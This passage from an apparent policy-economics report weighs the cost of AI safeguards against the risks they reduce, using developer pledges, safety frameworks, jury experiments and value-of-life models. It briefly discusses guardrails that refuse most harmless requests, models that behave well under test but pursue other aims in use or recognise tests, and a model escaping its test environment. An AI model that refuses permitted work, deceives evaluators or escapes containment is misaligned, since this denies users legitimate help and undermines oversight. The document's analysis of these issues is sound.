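Some monitors are so fast that the burden of running them is no excuse for omitting them. *MCAIR* (2026) reports a probe that scores each call to a model in less than 0.2 milliseconds, excluding the time to transfer the data. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple set of rules that took about 7 millionths of a second per task, while the model itself took 3.6 seconds. In one test, the rules withheld the model's answers on 186 tasks, 100 of which the model got wrong in a comparison run without the rules. Withholding as many answers at random would have caught about 130 errors, so these rules would fail a marginal test however little time they took.

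Monitors can also get credit for refusals the model would have made without them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined how many refusals a guardrail, or added safety layer, causes. One guardrail typically multiplied the cost of a query by 1.1 to 2.3. Another cost less in one setting but refused 76 to 100 per cent of harmless requests there. A developer that stacks several safeguards should count only what each one adds to the others, as in the table for measures A, B and C.

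Standard tests cost a frontier developer little in computing. *Risky-Bench* (2026) ran about 1,000 safety trials on each of seven models for an estimated $50 to $500 per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the median cost of testing one agent on eight general benchmarks at about $800, and *EarlyEval* (2026) found that a single run of one software benchmark could cost more than $2,200. Running a $2,200 test every day would cost about $800,000 a year, while the invented developer could gain up to $4 million a year from learning how dangerous its model is.

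People cost more than computing power. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts to defeat their prototype, not including the salaries of Anthropic's own staff. When European regulators weigh the burden of an evaluation, expert time and any delay to the launch will probably matter more than the cost of computing.

### When a cheaper method appears

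If B and C were screening systems and their costs fell to 3.5 per cent of the original, as computing costs did between Anthropic's two designs, B would cost $280,000 a year instead of $8 million. It would still avoid $2 million of expected loss, so the Hand formula would require it. C would cost $1.75 million instead of $50 million and avoid $1 million. The developer could still omit C under the Hand formula, but ALARP would require it even with a disproportion factor of 2. The lower costs would therefore add to the developer's duties even though its model was no more dangerous.

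A proportionality test therefore has to be rerun at least with each major release and whenever another company shows that a cheaper method works. The verifiers' six-monthly reports under the FRONTIER Act would be frequent enough for this if the bill included a marginal test. In a negligence case, an injured person could point out that Anthropic and Google both use probes on live products. A company without probes could then no longer excuse itself by calling them cutting-edge research.

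A steep fall in one safeguard's cost doesn't show that every safeguard will become cheap. Anthropic's researchers found their saving because they were looking for it, and a developer that never looks can truthfully keep reporting a high cost. A regulator could counter this by requiring developers to show which cheaper methods they have tried. Rerunning the test can also favour the developer, since a safeguard may start to refuse more harmless requests or overlap with a newer safeguard. With Fable 5, both sides of the comparison rose, because a more capable model made misuse more dangerous and wrongful refusals a greater loss to its users.

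### Failures that nobody can count

Most of these studies measure the cost of one safeguard against a kind of misuse that researchers already know how to recognise. None of them estimates the yearly probability of a catastrophe (P) or the loss it would cause (L). A safeguard that blocks 95 per cent of test attacks does not necessarily prevent 95 per cent of incidents, because a determined criminal can keep trying or switch to another company's model. A court could take the cost of a classifier from these papers with some confidence, but it would need other sources for P and L.

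The gap is wider for alignment effort. Huang and colleagues could measure the cost of safety training because another model could classify answers as harmful or harmless. If a model behaved well in tests but pursued some other aim once in use, researchers would find no failures and might record a method as successful, with a very low tax, when it had not worked at all. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem with its monitorability tests, which may be unrealistic and which models may increasingly recognise as tests.

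Canale's definition of alignment burden, the resources needed to reach a stated safety target, has the same limit. Nobody can estimate those resources without a way to tell whether a model has met the target. For hidden failures of this kind, a developer could not prove that alignment costs too much, and a regulator could not prove that a particular training method was worth its cost. They could still estimate the cost of restricting what the model may do or delaying its release.

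## What developers spend and promise

Developers rarely publish their total spending on safety, and studies of single safeguards do not measure it. The public record consists mainly of company filings, written safety policies and figures for the share of computing power devoted to safety. These sources are more useful for judging what developers can afford and whether they keep their promises than for judging how much safety is enough.

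### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years, and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. Less than a year later, after the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept the pledge, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team. According to the report, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using 20 per cent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent.

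The shortfall is hard to measure because OpenAI's pledge was vague. Quartz reports that one person told Fortune the company never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent a year for four years or 5 per cent a year. OpenAI later wrote in a letter that it had promised the computing power to AI safety, not to Superalignment, so it could count other teams' work. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the whole pledged amount would be 2 per cent of the new total. To enforce such a promise, a regulator would need the company to specify the total, the period and the work that counts.

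### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12 per cent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate computing power.

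The estimate covers a single week, and heavy testing before a launch could make any one week unusual. It also covers only research and development. The classifiers that screen customers' conversations presumably run on other chips, so the 6 per cent would not include them. If half of Anthropic's computing power served customers, safety research would use 3 per cent of the total.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. Those efforts may include considerable staff time, which a computing share does not count. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor measurements like these, which would help outsiders check such claims.

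### Safety in the accounts

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before it first sells shares to the public. The company reported revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. It puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments are about 24 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. The share sale in November raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

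A developer of this size would find it hard to claim that an ordinary safeguard would cause it financial hardship. The invented developer's measures A, B and C together cost $59 million a year, which is less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for nine months and about 3 per cent of its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter alone.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After that disclosure, the company would struggle to argue in court that nobody had foreseen such harm. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to play these down, because investors may see safety spending as money they will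 not get back.

American accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development, but the rules do not define AI safety. Training on human feedback makes a model less likely to help a criminal and more pleasant for customers. Security staff protect the public from a stolen model and the company from losing its most valuable asset. One company could honestly count all of this as safety spending while another counts only work with no commercial value. Headcounts have the same weakness, since one engineer may do both safety and commercial work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but an outsider cannot find those amounts in the accounts.

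Even perfect accounts would show only what a company spent on safety, not how much risk it removed. A developer that adopts A, B and C spends 59 times as much as one that adopts only A, but removes only 1.6 times as much risk. Anthropic's second generation of classifiers needed less than a twentieth of the computing power of the older design, so its spending on screening could have fallen while its protection improved. The amount a developer needs to spend also depends on how dangerous its models are, which budgets don't show. Spending figures can still undermine a company's claim that it cannot afford more. If the safety share fell steeply while models became more capable, a regulator would also have good reason to ask why.

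### The cost of complying and the cost of waiting

Official estimates of compliance costs mostly concern less powerful systems. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that making an average high-risk system worth €170,000 comply with the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 per cent of its value. Verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission made these estimates before legislators added rules for general-purpose models, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay. They also leave out the sales a developer loses while it waits, which could be a much larger cost.

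In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, faster and faster. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

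Nobody has published an estimate of what the wait would cost, but Anthropic's revenue allows a rough calculation. Mowshowitz puts the company's growth at 45 per cent over three months. If all of this growth came from better models, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 60 days, quarterly revenue would be about 21 per cent lower than without the wait, a loss of roughly $3.6 billion at the third-quarter level. On the same assumptions, a 14-day wait would cost about $900 million.

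The true cost could easily be lower. The wait restricts only the company's own research, so the company could still sell the new model in the meantime, along with its older ones. The invented developer's $12.5 billion loss from a three-month delay was based on the assumption that it had nothing else to sell. But a company that waited alone could permanently lose customers to its rivals, and Anthropic told investors that it would fall behind its rivals without recursive self-improvement. A law that bound every developer would remove much of that cost. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that a 14-day wait did not alarm investors, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

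The benefit of waiting is more doubtful. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This result depends on the forecasting model being right about how much AI will speed up research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion about the 14-day wait. Assuming that six more generations of models remain, the waits would add up to only 84 days even if all research stopped during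 each one.

Whether a marginal test would require the 60-day wait depends almost entirely on the size of the disaster. For the invented $10 billion incident, the wait could save at most $10 million a year in expected loss, so a cost of $3.6 billion would be grossly disproportionate. If the incident would cost $100 trillion, lowering its yearly chance from 10 in 10,000 to about 9.6 in 10,000 would be enough to justify one quarter's lost revenue.

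### Twelve safety policies and one scoring study

Most leading developers have published safety policies that describe when they will add safeguards or stop. Each policy is in effect a proportionality test the company chose for itself. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one.

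The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. Two researchers first scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

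The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33 and Cohere came last with 8. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The result was 54 per cent, three times the median. (Their detailed results give 51 per cent, because they use a lower figure for risk analysis.)

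The scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company would lose no points for breaking a detailed promise, while a careful one would score badly if its policy was vague. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, to write its policy. The finding that scores are low overall is more reliable than the ranking, although the researchers deliberately set a high standard for such a young industry.

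The most important gap for a proportionality test is that no company specified its tolerable risk by stating both how severe a harm it meant and how high a probability of that harm it would accept.

| Company | Harm its policy describes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
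| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined |

HSE's limit for major industrial sites, by contrast, specifies both a number of deaths, 50, and a probability, 1 in 5,000 a year. If the invented incident were a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure, its $10 billion of damage would be ten times xAI's figure and well below OpenAI's. Neither company's policy would determine whether the remaining 5 in 10,000 chance after measure A is acceptable.

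### When a competitor moves first

Some of the policies let safeguards depend on what rivals do. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. Under the May 2025 Anthropic policy they scored, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival developed a dangerous ability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise would not apply if a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe.

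There is some logic to this, because a criminal whom one company turns away may go to another. If four in five of the incidents that measure A prevents would happen anyway through a rival's model, A avoids $1 million of expected loss instead of $5 million and barely breaks even.

The argument for omitting a safety measure because criminals could turn to a competitor's model fails when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and each omits measure A for this reason. The combined yearly chance of an incident is then about 50 in 10,000, when it could have been 25 in 10,000. HSE's rule against counting risks outside an employer's control avoids this problem. The argument also doesn't apply to some accidents, such as a model escaping from its developer's own test environment, because better containment there doesn't make an escape more likely at a competitor.

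### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 policy set out levels of ability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if it could not provide adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. That was close to a feasibility standard with an upper limit on risk, because a developer that could not provide the safeguards had to stop, regardless of the cost.

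In February 2026 the company replaced it with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are demanding. For instance, a developer whose models could greatly speed up AI research should make a strong argument that even employees with the highest level of access could not use them to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic no longer commits to meeting these standards by itself. It promises to publish goals, grade its own progress, and report on its models' risks every three to six months.

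Each report must explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. That is a whole-activity test, like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The policy also allows Anthropic to argue that a model's risk matters less because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic calls this "marginal risk analysis", but it differs from a marginal test. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and the trust that oversees its mission must both approve the report.

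Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its position in the race.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It leads, and no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| One rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

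The last commitment resembles a negligence rule, because it depends on both the improvement in safety and the cost of achieving it. None of the three commitments would require Anthropic to delay if a careless rival were about equally advanced, which is when commercial pressure would be greatest.

The company's main reason was a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. It had put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place "at reasonable costs to the operation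 of the company", but did not expect this to hold for more powerful models. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders now expect the company to make some effort, but not to do anything that would much interfere with its business plans. He writes that they also ask why any other developer should commit itself if Anthropic will not. The organisers of a November 2026 statement that gathered more than 1,000 signatures also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitments to pause.

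The critics have the stronger argument about impossibility. A company that cannot build a safeguard can still stop, which is what the old policy required. Competition made stopping unattractive, and Anthropic conceded that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause alone while others raced ahead. The collective action argument is harder to dismiss, because a pause by one company might well achieve little. But it depends on predictions that Anthropic has a financial interest in believing, about what rivals would do and how much good Anthropic would do by staying in front.

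In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Its 14-day wait and its postponed training run later that year show that it was still willing to accept some delay without a legal duty to do so. Customers and regulators can rely less on such choices than on the old commitment, because the company can reverse them at any time.

### Custom in a race

Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do, and these policies are a convenient record of that. But developers under the same pressure to release their next model are likely to skip the same precautions. Agreement among twelve of them is therefore weaker evidence of reasonable care than twelve independent judgements would be, especially when several measure themselves against one another.

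The best practice on each criterion is a more useful standard than the average, because a company cannot easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. If a regulator drew its list of good practice from these commitments, the median company's score would rise from 18 to 54 per cent.

It would still leave gaps where no developer has a practice worth copying. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. None specified a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. On both points, a regulator would have to require more than anything the industry has promised.

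## Experiments and surveys on how people judge safety trade-offs

Suppose the developer in the example leaves out measures B and C because they cost more than the losses they would prevent, and the incident then happens. Under the Hand formula, the developer took reasonable care. In an American injury suit, it would usually have to persuade a jury of that, and juries have sometimes punished companies heavily after learning that the companies had weighed lives against money.

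### The Ford Pinto

On 28 May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with burns over his entire body. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. According to the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, the jurors wanted the punishment to exceed the $124 million Ford had earned from the Pinto. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

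Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, upheld the reduced award on appeal. Ford's crash tests had shown the fuel tank leaking at about 21 miles an hour. A package of changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour, and the car that hit Gray's was travelling at 28 to 37. In April 1971 Ford's engineers recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting two years to fit protective devices that cost $4 to $8 a car. Tamura concluded that Ford had put off the repairs by "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

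The famous Pinto memo is a different document. Mother Jones printed the memo's figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), the year before the verdict.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
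| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137 million** |

Ford's analysts wrote the memo containing this table in 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for years, to argue against a proposed federal rule. They estimated the cost of fuel leaks in rollovers across all manufacturers' cars and light trucks. According to WardsAuto, which draws on a 1991 paper by the law professor Gary Schwartz, they were not predicting what Ford would pay in lawsuits. Many people nevertheless came to believe that Ford had used the table to decide that letting Pinto buyers burn was cheaper than spending $11 a car. MacCoun describes the memo in much that way in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*.

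The memo's weakest point was the price it put on a death. If it had used about $690,000 instead of $200,000, the change's benefits would have equalled its costs. Even at $200,000, the costs were about 2.8 times the benefits, so a regulator using a disproportion factor of 3 would have required the change. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) argues that carmakers generally set the price of a death too low because they based it on court awards to bereaved families. Those awards mostly replace lost earnings, and the value people place on reducing their risk of death is about ten times as high.

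The Pinto verdict doesn't show whether jurors were punishing Ford for doing a cost-benefit calculation or for selling a car it knew to be dangerous, and later verdicts against carmakers are similarly unclear. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* describes the case of a six-year-old boy who died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A new latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. In 1999 another jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion over a car fire, partly because the company had compared the cost of design changes with the risk of burns.

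### Viscusi's mock jurors

An experiment can separate people's reactions to a company's risk analysis from their reactions to its safety decision. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 jury-eligible people an account of a car accident. In some versions the company had analysed the risk before deciding against a safety improvement, and in others it had decided without an analysis. The kind of analysis also varied, including the value the company put on a life.

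Viscusi found that mock jurors were no less likely to award punitive damages when a company had soundly compared costs and benefits. They awarded more when the company had used a higher value of life, as government agencies do. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, in which people who do not know what sum would be right start from a number they have seen. A higher value of life gave the jurors a larger starting number.

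The working paper's abstract reports that analysing the trade-off made punitive awards more frequent, whereas the published abstract reports only that a sound analysis did not make them less likely. Even the weaker finding is enough to worry a developer, because a careful analysis offers no protection and a generous one can increase the damages.

If the hypothetical incident killed 1,000 people, a developer that had valued each life at $200,000 would have a total of $200 million in its files. A developer that had used $9.1 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure when Viscusi wrote in 2015, would have a total of $9.1 billion. The higher value would have given the second developer reason to buy more safeguards, but its lawyers would also have to explain a more alarming document.

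Viscusi suggests that jurors make the wrong comparison. In the Chrysler case, they could compare 50 cents with the death of a child whose name they knew. Under the Hand formula, they would instead compare the cost of spending 50 cents on every vehicle with the expected deaths among everyone who rode in one. The second comparison is even harder to picture for an AI safeguard, because nobody can say whom it saved.

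### Whether jurors follow the Hand formula

A later experiment tested the Hand formula more directly. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003) describes it in a review of a book of studies by Viscusi, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and three others. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a defect in an airliner. In every version the repair cost more than the accidents it could be expected to prevent, so the airline would not have been negligent under the formula. Punitive damages require something worse than negligence, but 84 per cent of participants voted for them.

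Discussion among jurors does not seem to solve the problem. In another of the book's studies, mock juries considered four real cases in which the courts had ultimately ruled out punitive damages, and 58 per cent of the juries voted to award them. The researchers also found that deliberation made awards larger and more variable.

Explaining the economics better to jurors may not help much either. Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the award depended on how the company presented its analysis. In a second experiment, jurors received model instructions for calculating efficient damages but would not or could not follow them.

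Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that mock jurors misapplied negligence rules most seriously when the probability of harm was low and the possible loss was large, which is the kind of case that matters most in AI. State judges made fewer errors and were less inclined to think any risk above zero was too much.

In an experiment by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie, people judged a railway's conduct more harshly when they knew an accident had happened. Judges were less susceptible to this hindsight effect than jurors. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes that such results justify taking punitive damages away from juries. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticizes the book that Feigenson reviewed for avoidance, error and overreaching.

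Feigenson's own criticism is more moderate. He accepts that mock jurors departed from the economic rule but doubts that the rule is the right measure of their performance. Punitive damages also express retribution for conduct that people find reprehensible, a purpose the book largely ignores. He also notes that ExxonMobil paid for part of the research, but he does not hold the funding against the work.

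This objection has some force. A participant who punished the airline may have misunderstood the arithmetic, or may have agreed with Keating that a company should not save money by leaving strangers at risk of death, and a vote for punitive damages is consistent with either. Whichever explanation is right, the experiments show that a developer cannot count on jurors to accept the Hand formula. They are weaker evidence about the size of real awards, because reading a short account is very different from sitting through a six-month trial like Ford's.

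### What people call reasonable

Courts mostly give jurors the word "reasonable" rather than a formula. Jaeger (2021) points out that the word has no agreed definition, even though American injury law depends on it. Some scholars take it to mean what people commonly do, and others take it to mean what people ought to do.

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, found that ordinary people treat reasonable conduct as partly what is common and partly what is good. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, reviews the later evidence and concludes that people have an intermediate standard in mind, which is less demanding than a strict moral rule and does not look like an intuitive comparison of costs and benefits. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, argue that the concept has a common core across languages and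 legal systems, so jurors and judges in different countries may not differ much in how they judge whether a developer acted reasonably.

For the hypothetical developer, such a standard could be stricter or more lenient than the Hand formula. If most of its competitors had adopted measure A and jurors thought adopting all three measures was ideal, they might expect the developer to adopt both A and B, even though B costs four times as much as the loss it avoids. If most competitors had adopted nothing, jurors might excuse a developer that had done slightly more than the rest, even if it had skipped a measure as cheap as A.

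### What people would pay, and how to ask them

A legislature could survey the public on how much it would pay for safety, but economists usually prefer to infer the answer from wages. In Viscusi's example, workers get an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, which works out to $9.1 million per expected death. But those workers chose the job and were paid for the danger, whereas most people whom an AI incident might hurt would not have chosen the risk or been paid for it.

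People's answers to direct questions depend heavily on the wording. Viscusi borrows an illustration from a 1993 book by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who asked whether a regulation that saves ten lives a year for forty years is worth $100 billion. That is $250 million a life, but the total is hard to judge. Breyer then asked whether people would pay $48,077 extra for a new car that was 5 per cent less likely to kill them, which few would.

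The invented measures show how the same facts can produce opposite impressions. Suppose the incident would kill 1,000 people in a country of 300 million, and we count only the deaths.

| Measure | Yearly cost per inhabitant | Cut in the remaining chance of disaster | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 cents | 50% | $2 million |
| B | 2.7 cents | 40% | $40 million |
| C | 17 cents | 33% | $500 million |

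A pollster could ask about C by asking whether people would pay 17 cents a year to cut the chance of a disaster by a third, or whether a company should spend $500 million for each death it prevents. The first question would probably get far more support. Neither question includes the chance of the disaster before the cut, which was only 3 in 10,000, and adding it might change the answers again.

Opinion polls on AI are useful for this purpose only if they specify how much would be given up for safety. Someone who agrees that companies should develop AI more slowly for the sake of safety may have in mind a delay of two weeks or of ten years. Expert surveys on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe collect opinions only about P, the probability of harm. Two researchers who agree on P may still disagree completely about whether it is tolerable. To help set a disproportion factor or an upper limit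 on risk, a survey would have to give respondents the probability, the number of deaths and the cost, and then vary the wording to see which answers stay the same.

### A reason not to write the calculation down

If jurors punish a company for comparing lives with money, its lawyers have reason to advise against the comparison. Viscusi thinks this happened in the car industry. In the 1970s and 1980s, all the major American carmakers studied the costs and risks of their designs in detail. In 2014, GM paid a $35 million fine for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that had caused thirteen documented deaths. The company's 315-page investigation contained no mention of a study of the safety of the switch or any other part. GM had told its staff to avoid words such as "defect".

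Viscusi infers that hostile verdicts led carmakers to stop weighing safety against cost. This is plausible, but GM's silence may have had other causes, since a company that hopes to avoid a recall also has reason not to write about a defect. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) is more tentative, suggesting that past experience in court may be why companies do little systematic balancing of the two.

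For a very rare incident, the fear of punishment may not outweigh the value of knowing the risk. Under strict liability, learning the true danger and adopting A saves the invented developer $4 million a year. Suppose its written analysis would add $4.8 billion in punitive damages after an incident, as much as the GM jury imposed. With A in place, the yearly chance of an incident is 5 in 10,000, so the expected penalty is $2.4 million a year. That is less than the saving, so the investigation is still worthwhile. Under negligence, where the developer may gain nothing by investigating, the same penalty would be another reason not to investigate. The threat of punitive damages would also be a stronger deterrent for a company that expects frequent lawsuits over less serious harms, because each new plaintiff could use the same document.

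California now requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so they must write something about risk. They can still be vague about how much risk they accept, and all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored were vague about it. A cautious lawyer would probably have recommended this, though the companies' actual reasons may have been different.

### Experts in place of juries

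One remedy is to have regulators or expert auditors apply the test. They would assess a safeguard before anyone had been hurt, so neither hindsight nor a particular victim could influence their judgment. They could also compare figures from many companies. The US Department of Transportation openly puts a price on lives when it sets rules for cars and lorries. Viscusi's finding that judges made fewer errors than jurors gives this remedy some experimental support, although judges are not safety engineers and some of them showed hindsight bias too.

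Licensed verifiers like those the FRONTIER Act proposes would not be enough, because the bill leaves ordinary negligence suits in place. A plaintiff's lawyer could still read a jury the frank analysis a developer wrote for its verifier. Viscusi therefore wants legal protection for companies that analyse risks. Sunstein, Viscusi and their co-authors would also let judges set punitive damages, or have specialists draw up a schedule of awards.

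Protection for these analyses could easily go too far. If it had kept Ford's internal reports out of court, Grimshaw's lawyers could not have used the April 1971 report to show that managers knew of a $4 to $8 remedy. A better rule would let jurors see the analysis as evidence of what the company knew, and let a judge strike out any punishment based only on the company having done the analysis. The company would still be liable if it had ignored a safeguard worth its cost, or had made the safeguard look too expensive by undervaluing the people at risk.

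Experts are better placed than jurors to estimate what a safeguard costs and how much risk it removes, but they have no special authority to decide what a life is worth or what multiple of a safeguard's benefit a company should have to spend. If a legislature publicly set those two figures, an auditor could do the calculation without making those moral judgments, and a developer could show a jury that it had used the publicly set value of a life instead of its own.

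## Economic models of how much safety is worth buying

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the VSL is $10 million. Britain's value for a prevented death is defined the same way.

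To estimate the value of a statistical life, American agencies mostly rely on wage studies of the kind Viscusi described, while European agencies tend to ask people directly, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

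The same arithmetic can estimate how much each person would pay to avoid a risk from AI. At a VSL of $10 million, a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and, if the payment rises in proportion to the risk, $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. The economist Charles Jones uses the $100,000 figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), taking 1 per cent as a reasonable benchmark for the chance that AI kills everyone. This sum exceeds annual American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP per person.

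The payment cannot keep rising in proportion to the risk, because someone who earns $85,000 a year cannot pay $10 million to escape certain death. Wage studies measure small risks, and a 1 per cent risk is a hundred times the one in the example. Jones partly corrects for this by assuming that each further dollar a person gives up hurts more than the last.

Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent and gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by cutting back their economic activity. The cost of AI safety could likewise include output lost through delay. Jones concedes there is little sense that 4 per cent was the right amount.

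### Jones's model

Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. A representative person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end there is a single chance of extinction, which depends on how much society has spent. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

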